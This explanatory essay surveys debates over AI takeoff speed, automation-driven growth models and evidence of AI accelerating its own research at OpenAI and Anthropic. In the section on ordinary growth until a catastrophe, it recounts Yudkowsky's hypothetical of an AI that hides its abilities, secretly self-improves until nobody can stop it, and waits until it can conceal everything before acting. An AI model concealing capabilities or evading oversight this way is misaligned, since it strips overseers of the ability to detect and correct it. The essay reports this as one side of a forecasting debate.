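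Narayanan and Kapoor have discussed these questions with people who expect the opposite. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. In November 2025 the two sides issued a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply.

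Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. They expect people to move to other tasks when AI takes over one, and firms to hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems. Both sides also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed it within the next decade. Switching to new tasks wouldn't help displaced workers, because the AI would be better at switching too. When they wrote, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

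The second agreement appears to contradict the claim that no threshold of ability leads to sudden effects. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the contradiction by treating strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings. They think a company couldn't produce it in a laboratory, because a system would need long experience in real workplaces to become that reliable and adaptable, and gaining that experience would slow progress. *AI 2027* argues that progress inside the companies could be enough, particularly once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself in this way.

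Because both sides expect gradual change before strong AGI, most of the current evidence can't show which is right. Both would predict modest productivity growth and slow growth in software releases for 2026. High test scores don't settle the matter either. The joint statement predicted that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and accepted that this might happen even on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra came close to a perfect score in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that such scores wouldn't show that AI could easily take over the corresponding work.

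The statement was too cautious about science. Its signatories expected that AI would still not be discovering new science independently in early 2029. Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof wasn't fully independent, but it came more than two years before then. On ordinary tasks, none of the signatories would be very surprised if AI still couldn't be trusted to book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

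A better test of their disagreement would give a newly trained system an unfamiliar job in a real firm. If it soon worked as reliably as an experienced employee, without the developer first having to collect data from that kind of workplace, the main reason for expecting decades of gradual change would be much weaker. If each new occupation required years of trials, as driving did, Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be stronger, even if the same system could prove famous theorems.

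## The prediction of slow change followed by fast change

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to stay gradual for decades. Others accept much of their account of the present and expect AI short of AGI to have modest effects, but they predict that AGI will then change everything within a few years or even days. On this view, mundane AI and AGI are two successive phases.

A simple argument for the prediction is that limited AI systems have to be adapted to particular jobs, which costs money. For many jobs, such a system isn't worth building and installing, so early AI changes little. A general system would need much less adapting, so once one existed and was cheap, employers could use it for all those jobs at once.

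### Jumps and steep slopes

Writers on the subject call the fast phase "takeoff", but they disagree about what speeds up. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows. Ability can jump without a jump in impact if people are slow to adopt the new system.

Impact can also jump when ability improves only slightly, just as a virus starts to spread once each patient infects more than one other person. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point about nuclear chain reactions in September 2021, when he debated takeoff online with Paul Christiano, who also works on the risks of advanced AI.

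Change can also be very fast without any jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where the height barely changes from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still very steep. Tom Davidson, whose model the essay discusses, predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. If the share of jobs rose evenly, it would grow by a little over two percentage points a month. A historian could describe a slow phase and a fast one, but no month would stand out as the month AGI arrived.

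### Christiano's doubling test

"Slow" and "fast" are vague too. AI Impacts gives the definitions from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. It adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

In 2018 Christiano proposed an economic test for the speed of takeoff. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise. The four years must end before the single year begins. Without that condition, every one-year doubling would fall inside a four-year doubling, and every takeoff would count as slow.

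Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. If successive doublings took eight, four, two and one years, the economy would grow sixteenfold in fifteen years. Christiano would call that slow, though in Bostrom's terms it is closer to moderate. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems would already be transforming the world before the most powerful ones arrived. Yudkowsky thought this was misleading, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so the large effects they predict might also come later, counting from 2021.

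AI can improve gradually and still fail the test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. If the AI part starts very small and grows very quickly, it barely affects the total until it is about to overtake everything else. In a comment on the argument, Christiano worked through a simple case in which AI does the same work as people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. The result depends on how fast AI output grows. The table holds human output constant at 1:

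| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Whole economy over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | grows 2.9-fold | Slow |
| 3 | 1 | almost exactly doubles | Borderline |
| 4 | 0.5 | grows 1.5-fold | Fast |
| 10 | 0.125 | grows 1.1-fold | Fast |

At a factor of 3, ordinary growth in human output is enough to make the takeoff slow. Christiano thought AI output was growing faster than that when he wrote, but he expected other things to slow the takeoff, mainly that people and AI produce more together than separately. AI should therefore raise output well before it can replace anyone. He raised his estimate of the chance of fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, mostly for cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. He put the chance of anything like Yudkowsky's picture below 10%.

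The result of the test also depends on when superhuman AI arrives. People who expect it within a few years will tend to predict a fast takeoff by this test, even if they expect every ability to improve smoothly, because the economy would not have time for a four-year doubling first.

### Ordinary growth until a catastrophe

Yudkowsky mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The 5% was a rough figure, which Christiano corrected to 3–4%. In one version of the story, an AI that researchers are using on their own experiments becomes good at redesigning AI, realises that it should hide its abilities, and secretly improves itself until nobody can stop it. Economic growth figures would show no sign of this beforehand.

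One of his reasons for expecting so little warning was that regulation keeps useful technology out of the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time was spent getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. Only an AI powerful enough to get around governments, he argued, would escape this limit.

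The history of intelligence also worried him, because chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the biological equipment behind human intelligence but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. An AI's incentives could also change abruptly, because an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting.

Christiano replied that weaker versions of a technology usually come first and are usually useful, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He argued that if some system could transform the world in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and somebody would have used it. He thought chimpanzees were a poor comparison because evolution never selected them for science or engineering, while developers select AI systems for usefulness at every stage. On regulation, he thought it improbable that every country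 would refuse to build the things AI could help produce, such as solar panels, robots and semiconductors.

Yudkowsky answered that the Wright brothers did build prototypes before the Flyer, but that none was simply a Flyer that went 80% slower. He also thought that breakthroughs often come from odd projects that few people are funding. Christiano expected so much money to go into AI that such cheap breakthroughs would be rare. Spending has since grown as he expected. OpenAI alone has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. This makes it less likely that a small, obscure team will build AGI first. It doesn't answer the argument about concealment, because a well-funded system could also have reasons to hide what it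 can do, and its usefulness to customers would reveal little about those reasons.

### Could earlier systems transform the world first?

In 2023 Christiano discussed the same question with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff. Christiano complained that people on that side never treated AI's growing revenue as evidence against them. He suggested a way to do it. Suppose that if takeoff is fast, AI's yearly revenue beforehand could reach a limit anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Revenue of about $1 billion, his estimate for 2023, had already passed two of the six steps. People who expected a slow takeoff had predicted that it would pass all of them, so the evidence favoured their view by a factor of:

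1 / (4/6) = 1.5

At $100 billion, revenue would have passed four steps and the factor would be 3. Someone who began with even odds would then give slow takeoff a 75% chance.

Byrnes rejected the calculation because it used a prediction he had never made. He didn't think language models were an early form of AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about their revenue, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly a radioactive element decays. He also thought anyone could have foreseen a $1 billion market, since translation alone was reportedly worth $60 billion a year.

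Christiano replied that this wouldn't work for a claim about takeoff. If systems short of AGI transformed the world first, he would care much less about the concept of AGI, and the takeoff would have been slow. So anyone who thinks AGI starts the fast phase also predicts that earlier systems won't come close to transforming the world.

Byrnes accepted this, but said that earlier systems could have as much impact as the internet, the car or the printing press and then plateau. That impact would be enormous by everyday standards, but AGI would still arrive in a recognisable world, and the earlier systems' failures might teach people little about its dangers. He expected language models mainly to assist skilled people, though he admitted he could be wrong. Christiano asked what would cause the plateau, and why AI could be worth $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion.

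Byrnes's position is coherent, but it depends on excluding language models from the path to AGI. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived with language, could describe the same events as AGI having slow effects. Byrnes's position is also hard to test until we see whether growth stops. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence against Byrnes's expectation that language models would mainly assist skilled people.

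### Predictions and the figures for late 2026

AI has spread widely. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in July that it had more than 1 billion active users across all uses of its models. In August, ChatGPT alone passed a billion weekly users, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. Even so, PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was approaching that mark seven months later than OpenAI had projected. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users.

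OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and less than 0.05% of world output. The company calculates this figure by adding subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so it measures the current pace of sales rather than money earned over a year. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's revenue is higher, so the two companies together probably take in more than $100 billion a year at the current pace.

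In 2021 Christiano expected coding assistants to improve steadily. He guessed that OpenAI's Codex would start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would give at most about $320 million by 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly earn far more than that from programming tools, so he was right that revenue would grow but greatly underestimated how fast. He also thought that before any catastrophe of the kind Yudkowsky feared, AI revenue would probably reach trillions of dollars and world output would very likely grow by 10% in some year.

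Yudkowsky made fewer predictions. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He could imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry by about 2031, but AI revenue and investment in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" to him. He agreed that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look like the beginning of the future Christiano predicted. They found no equivalent early sign of the future Yudkowsky predicted, and Christiano observed that Yudkowsky couldn't win the bet until the world ended.

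The figures are evidence against the most extreme two-phase story, in which AI remains a curiosity until somebody builds AGI. They favour slow takeoff by a factor of about three under Christiano's method. They are only weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Byrnes, who both allowed for AI to become a large industry before AGI. Economic growth has shown no break, with US output per hour rising at 2.1% a year, but this doesn't refute Christiano, because he never said when the first four-year doubling would begin.

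Christiano said he would be very confident of a slow takeoff once AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars. Getting from $100 billion to even $10 trillion would take about four years if revenue tripled annually and almost seven if it doubled. OpenAI's two months of flat revenue could be an early sign of Byrnes's plateau. The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* quotes an analyst who says share prices fell in the autumn because of fears that AI won't earn as much as investors hoped. But the report attributes much of the slowdown to a weak reception for one model, GPT-6.2, and customers can also switch to Anthropic. Several flat years across the industry would be much better evidence of a plateau.

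### Forethought's three trajectories

Whether the change is gradual or sudden affects how people should prepare for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that if takeoff is sudden, whoever has the first powerful AI controls the process, so the technical details have to be right beforehand. The slower the takeoff, the more it makes sense to build the ability to influence governments and companies.

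In *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks which changes will come first and describes three possible trajectories.

In the first scenario, a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads to rapid self-improvement, and the world suddenly faces superintelligence with governments and other institutions much the same as today. The mundane phase then matters mainly as time to prepare. Forethought would use it to get ready to automate safety research, and perhaps to arrange a coordinated slowdown at the critical moment. Most other problems could wait until superintelligent AI could help with them.

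In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents drive growth in many industries before any intelligence explosion. Society learns by trial and error how to manage agents of roughly human ability, while large numbers of people lose their jobs and a few become extremely rich. This mundane phase determines who is in power when AGI arrives. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a newsletter version of the essay, suggests planning for the possibility that governments can't keep up with private groups, or that somebody takes them over. Plans that need strong political will might also become more realistic, because AI would be a much bigger public issue. Legal rules for AI agents become urgent, though they would be a distraction on the silent path.

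In the third trajectory, "epistemics first", AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It becomes part of the platforms they already use and increasingly determines what they see and trust. If this goes well, leaders will understand their situation far better than anyone can today, and large-scale agreements may become possible. If it goes badly, AI assistants will mislead many of the people who rely on them. The mundane phase therefore affects how well humanity handles what follows. Useful work now would include finding ways to measure how trustworthy tools are and preparing for much more ambitious cooperation.

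Forethought argues that planning only for AGI is a bet on something close to the silent path, and a poor one, because current systems already seem close to being able to cause large changes and technology rarely advances in big jumps. Adoption can also be quick. Smartphones and automated translation went from niche to widespread in less than a decade, and companies can add AI to services people already use, as they did with spam filters in email. Early changes are easier to predict than later ones, and only people alive before they happen can shape them. Work on later problems may matter little once AI can do the same work in huge amounts.

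The best case for concentrating on AGI holds even if the silent path is unlikely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that there would be much less safety work in total in a fast takeoff, so each extra piece would make more difference. Suppose the silent path has a 20% chance, and a year's work aimed at it would do five times as much good if it happened as a year's work aimed at the other paths would do if one of them happened. The expected values are then 0.2 × 5 = 1 for work on the silent path and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for work on the others, so work on the silent path is the better choice. If it did only three times as much good, its expected value would fall to 0.6 and work on the other paths would be better.

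Forethought accepts that neglect makes such work more valuable, but finds many of the proposals for the silent path underwhelming, a judgement it calls subjective. It doesn't think concentrating on that path is clearly wrong. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also thought people should try to make a slow takeoff more likely. Forethought similarly suggests speeding up the AI tools that would help society cope with the rest.

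Forethought expects these changes to overlap, and late 2026 has elements of more than one trajectory. A billion people ask chatbots for information every week, which looks like the beginning of the third, but there is little sign yet of a turbocharged economy. Anthropic has warned investors that AI may soon dramatically accelerate its progress. If research inside a few companies sped up sharply while the world economy kept growing at 3%, the silent path would be more likely than Forethought believed a year earlier, regardless of how many people used chatbots.

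## Full automation and AI research as possible turning points

A smooth process can still have a real threshold, such as the infection rate above which a virus spreads. If AI has one, the division into a slow phase and a fast phase would be more than a choice of words. The two main candidates are the point at which machines would do so much of the work that the number of workers no longer limits the economy, and the point at which AI would be so useful in AI research that each improvement brings the next one sooner.

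### Half of all jobs, or nearly all

Steve Newman, who contrasted AlphaZero with Waymo's cars, argues that automating half of all jobs would lead to an ordinary new equilibrium, and that runaway growth requires automating nearly all jobs. While plenty of jobs remain, displaced workers can move to them. The economy then produces more, but it still needs people and can't grow much faster than their work allows.

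A very simple model shows the difference. Suppose that an economy needs many tasks in fixed proportions, just as a car needs one engine and four wheels. Machines can do a share *f* of these tasks in unlimited amounts, and all the workers move to the rest. If machines do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, so output doubles. In general, automation multiplies output by:

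1 / (1 − *f*)

| Share of tasks automated | Share left to people | Output (1 = no automation) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |
| 99% | 1% | 100 |

If the first half takes 20 years, automation adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, which is roughly the world economy's current growth rate. If going from 90% to 99% takes five years, automation adds about 58 percentage points.

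In this model, growth speeds up even when automation proceeds at a constant pace. Suppose machines take over another 2.5% of all tasks every year, so full automation takes 40 years. Output grows by 2.6% in the first year, by 5.3% in the year after machines reach the halfway point, by 33% in the year after they reach 90%, and by 100% in the thirty-ninth year. Growth therefore has a slow phase and a fast one, but the only exceptional point is the end, where *f* reaches 1 and the formula gives infinite output. In a real economy, something other than labour would limit output before then.

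Counting automated tasks would also be an unreliable way to tell how close full automation was, because output depends on the small share of tasks that remains. If machines were estimated to do 97% of tasks, accurate to within two percentage points, output could be anywhere from 20 to 100 times its original level.

### Demand, new tasks and machines

The model's harshest assumption is that tasks can't replace one another. In reality, people buy more of what becomes cheap, so work that only humans can do may matter less than the table suggests. The elasticity of substitution, here called *σ*, is zero in the simple model. For values between 0 and 1, the same calculation multiplies output by:

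(1 / (1 − *f*))^(1 / (1 − *σ*))

| Share of tasks automated | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 0.25 | *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 464 | 10,000 |

Demirer and colleagues estimated that *σ* is 0.25 for AI and human effort in software, though the figure for a whole economy could be quite different. If *σ* were 1 or more, unlimited machine output in even a few tasks would be enough for unlimited growth. Newman's "nearly all" therefore depends on demand. The history of food suggests that *σ* is low for at least some important goods. As farms became far more productive, people spent a smaller share of their income on food.

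New tasks would make growth slower than the model predicts. If people think of new tasks for themselves as quickly as machines learn the old ones, *f* never gets close to 1. Strong AGI would prevent this by learning the new tasks first. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that the weakest sector may also limit growth in the long run.

The model also treats machines as free. Suppose instead that machines do every task, including building more machines, and that it takes $3 worth of them to produce $1 of output a year. Their owners invest a quarter of the output in new machines, and 5% of the existing ones wear out annually. The economy then grows each year by:

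0.25 / 3 − 0.05 ≈ 0.03

That is about 3%, the same as today, with nobody working. If only $0.70 worth of machines could produce the same output, growth would be about 31%. So full automation doesn't guarantee rapid growth, but it changes what growth depends on. An economy can't double its workforce in a year however much it invests, but it might be able to double its machines.

This is a difference in kind, and it matters in economists' fuller models, where growth generally accelerates sharply once machines can replace people in production and build more of themselves. How much it accelerates depends on how well the machines replace people and on inputs that are fixed or slow to expand, such as land, minerals and energy. A robot factory that doubles its output every year also needs twice as much electricity every year, and power stations take a long time to build.

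### A feedback loop in research

AI companies don't need to automate plumbing or nursing to speed up their own research, so a research feedback loop could begin long before machines did most jobs. Such a loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), but the term is used almost as loosely as "AGI". *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a report by OpenAI, defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. By that definition, RSI has clearly begun. Others reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, which AI has not done.

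In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) prefer to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and every other outside input stay the same.

A model with two parameters shows when this would happen. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the amount of computing power is fixed. Let *A* be the quality of AI, measured by how much research a given set of chips can do, so that doubling *A* doubles the research effort. The first parameter, *a*, is the return to that effort. If *a* is 0.6, doubling the effort produces only about 52% more results, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. The second, *b*, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.4, each doubling of *A* reduces the progress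 from a given amount of research by 24%. The two effects combine to give:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(*a* − *b*)

Here *k* is a constant. Progress accelerates if *a* is greater than *b* and slows down if it is smaller. When *a* − *b* is 0.2, as in the example, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by 15%. When it is −0.2, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%. The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes a year:

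| *a* − *b* | Sixth doubling | Eleventh doubling | Total for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 months | 3 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

In the first row, the doublings become so short that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Other writers use the phrase for any period in which years' worth of progress happens in months.

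The point where *a* equals *b* is a real dividing line, like one infection per patient in an epidemic, but crossing it would be undramatic. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take about ten and a half months on one side of the line and nearly fourteen on the other. Luck in research could easily cause a difference that large, so several generations of AI might pass before anyone could be sure which side they were on.

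### Estimates of the loop's strength

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. On this model, the explosion follows only if *a* is greater than *b*.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence using *r*, which is *a* divided by *b* in the model above. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. The paper cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and arrived at central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in this range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else held progress back, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data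 are limited. Both conditions are also demanding, since *r* may not stay constant as the easier ideas run out.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. A model five points better than the last would need to double research productivity, but recent models have raised it by a little over 50%. They add that the effect has been growing lately, so it could reach the threshold soon.

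The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the shortfall is much larger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Nobody in this exchange thought the loop had already crossed the threshold, but a 1.7-fold gap could close within a few generations of models.

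Research doesn't have to be fully automated before the loop crosses the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that depend on one another, and assumes that better AI steadily shrinks the share that only people can do. Combining the two simple models gives a rough estimate of how quickly that share has to shrink. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and *a* and *b* are still 0.6 and 0.4, each doubling of *A* has to cut the human share by about 37% to keep progress steady, for example from 50% to 31.5%. With any larger cut, progress would accelerate while people were still doing almost a third of the tasks.

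### Computing power, time and uneven help

Computing power is the most disputed limit. AI systems doing research need chips both to run and to conduct experiments, and a company with a fixed supply of chips can't double its experiments just because it has twice as many good ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether more thinking can make up for a lack of computing power for experiments. Their two models produced opposite results. In the first, thinking and computing power are strong substitutes, so the loop of AI improving AI could accelerate on a fixed supply of chips. The second assumes that experiments must grow with the largest AI models, and its elasticity of substitution is close to zero, which means that more thinking would achieve little without more chips.

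Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, which would favour the second model. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better AI researchers might find ways to do this more often.

In a middle case, research uses both thinking and physical inputs, and whether progress speeds up depends on the weight given to thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research effort in general this way and estimates the weight on thinking at about 0.7, from labour's share of research spending. With that weight, the return to extra thinking in the earlier example falls from 0.6 to 0.42, barely above *b*, so each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by only about 1%. For AI research in particular, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers'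 salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third and the same assumptions about ideas, the return falls to 0.2, *a* − *b* becomes −0.2, and progress slows down.

Better AI brings in more revenue, which companies use to buy more chips and build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly already happening inside individual companies. It is slower than the software loop because a company can put a new model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chip factories and data centres take years to build.

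AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost $1 million, and AI research can make only one of them cheaper. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost falls only from $2 million to $1 million, so efficiency doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and its start might look exactly like the start of an explosion to people living through it.

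Time is another limit. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks a minimum time between generations is a particularly likely limit. Progress would begin at the pace of human research, speed up as machines took over, and settle at a new, much higher rate when the generations couldn't get any shorter. For example, if each generation doubled *A* and took at least three months, *A* could grow at most sixteenfold a year. There would still be a slow phase followed by a fast one, but with a period of acceleration in between and no explosion at the end.

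### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI has published more detailed figures than most companies on how much of its research AI does. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

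The November report compares how often agents finished tasks without help in March and in October. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The results also varied greatly by type of work, as the report and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* show:

| Type of work | Completed without help |
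|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so part of the improvement since March may not come from better models. The success rate also covers only delegated tasks, not all research. If researchers give agents only the work that suits them, agents could succeed at every task and still do very little of the research that matters.

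An agent with a 46% success rate is a long way from doing research independently. Suppose a project consists of ten three-hour tasks, each of which depends on the one before, and nobody corrects mistakes. An agent that succeeds at 46% of such tasks would finish about 1 project in 2,400. Even at 79%, it would finish fewer than 1 in 10. This calculation is too pessimistic, because real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, but it helps explain why people stay involved. In the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

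Naam describes the same problem in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents could complete research tasks with 80% reliability only if the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. Forecasts based on test scores implied that the agents could handle tasks that take several hours. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the tests differ from the real tasks, but Naam adds that the gap between forecast and actual performance kept widening between June and October.

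People also still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Staff working on later training and safety monitoring still attributed all their main ideas to people. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last long.

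*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports the view that judgement is the weak point. A team led from Princeton gave AI agents the main questions of two unreleased AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them on the basis of poor data, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of trying something else. They also left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

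OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more and more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. This is the fixed-proportions model applied to a laboratory. If agents did 80% of the tasks instantly and people did the rest, research would go at most five times as fast, and any further speedup would have to come from the remaining 20%.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

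The best evidence that AI is already speeding up the whole research process comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's score on its own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3, and that its best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

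Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed much of the strongest evidence from the published version. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further cautions from METR: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

Individual productivity is a much worse guide. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these informal polls very little weight. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean 8 times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He calculates that each researcher's total output has still more than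 doubled if the new code is as good as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz takes the METR findings to mean that AI could be improving itself without people within a year. He calls this a naive extrapolation and notes that METR found no clear bottleneck. METR had little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

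The pace of research can double without the acceleration being self-sustaining. A better microscope might make every biologist permanently twice as productive without bringing the next microscope any sooner. Evidence that the loop sustains itself would require the pace to keep rising while the number of staff and chips stayed the same, and Anthropic was adding computing power throughout. The findings still make Naam's estimate harder to accept, since a loop that had to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself would be unlikely to cause most of a doubling in a single year. They are easier to reconcile with Cunningham and colleagues' view that the loop is below the threshold but getting stronger.

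### Why neither threshold is AGI

Most definitions of AGI require far too little automation to mark the start of runaway growth. A system could outperform people at "most economically valuable work", as OpenAI's charter puts it, or pass Mann's test by doing only a little over half of that work. In the fixed-proportions model, automating half of all work would double output, perhaps over decades. Definitions that require all cognitive tasks are also insufficient because they leave out physical work. If physical tasks were 30% of the total and people still had to do them, output would rise to at most 3.3 times its original level. The joint statement's strong AGI, which can do virtually everything people can, comes closest, but growth would still depend on how quickly machines could build more machines.

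The research threshold also differs from AGI in that it doesn't require generality. An AI system might become very good at improving training methods while remaining unable to run an office or finish a jigsaw puzzle. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help improve AI, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones. Christiano's doubling test would not detect this until it affected world output.

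Conversely, a system could meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI and contribute little to AI research, since typical people can't do AI research. Karnofsky's PASTA is a closer match, because he defines it by the automation of science. But automating all the research still leads to acceleration only if *a* is greater than *b*. Whether it is depends partly on how hard the remaining ideas are to find, which is not a property of any AI system, so testing one can't reveal it.

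Narayanan and Kapoor, who are on the opposite side of the debate, reach the same conclusion. *AGI is not a milestone* recommends early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, but says that definitions of AGI don't capture it, because either AGI or recursive self-improvement could come long before the other.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the think tank RAND also treat the two separately in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). They define AGI roughly as OpenAI's charter does, but they consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in capabilities. They suggest that governments should rethink their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. In the fixed-proportions model, research at that point goes only about twice as fast, so the warning could well come before the loop sustains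 itself. However, governments would first have to decide whether to measure code, working hours or important ideas. Automating half of one is very different from automating half of another, and OpenAI's agents are much closer to producing half of the code than half of the important ideas.

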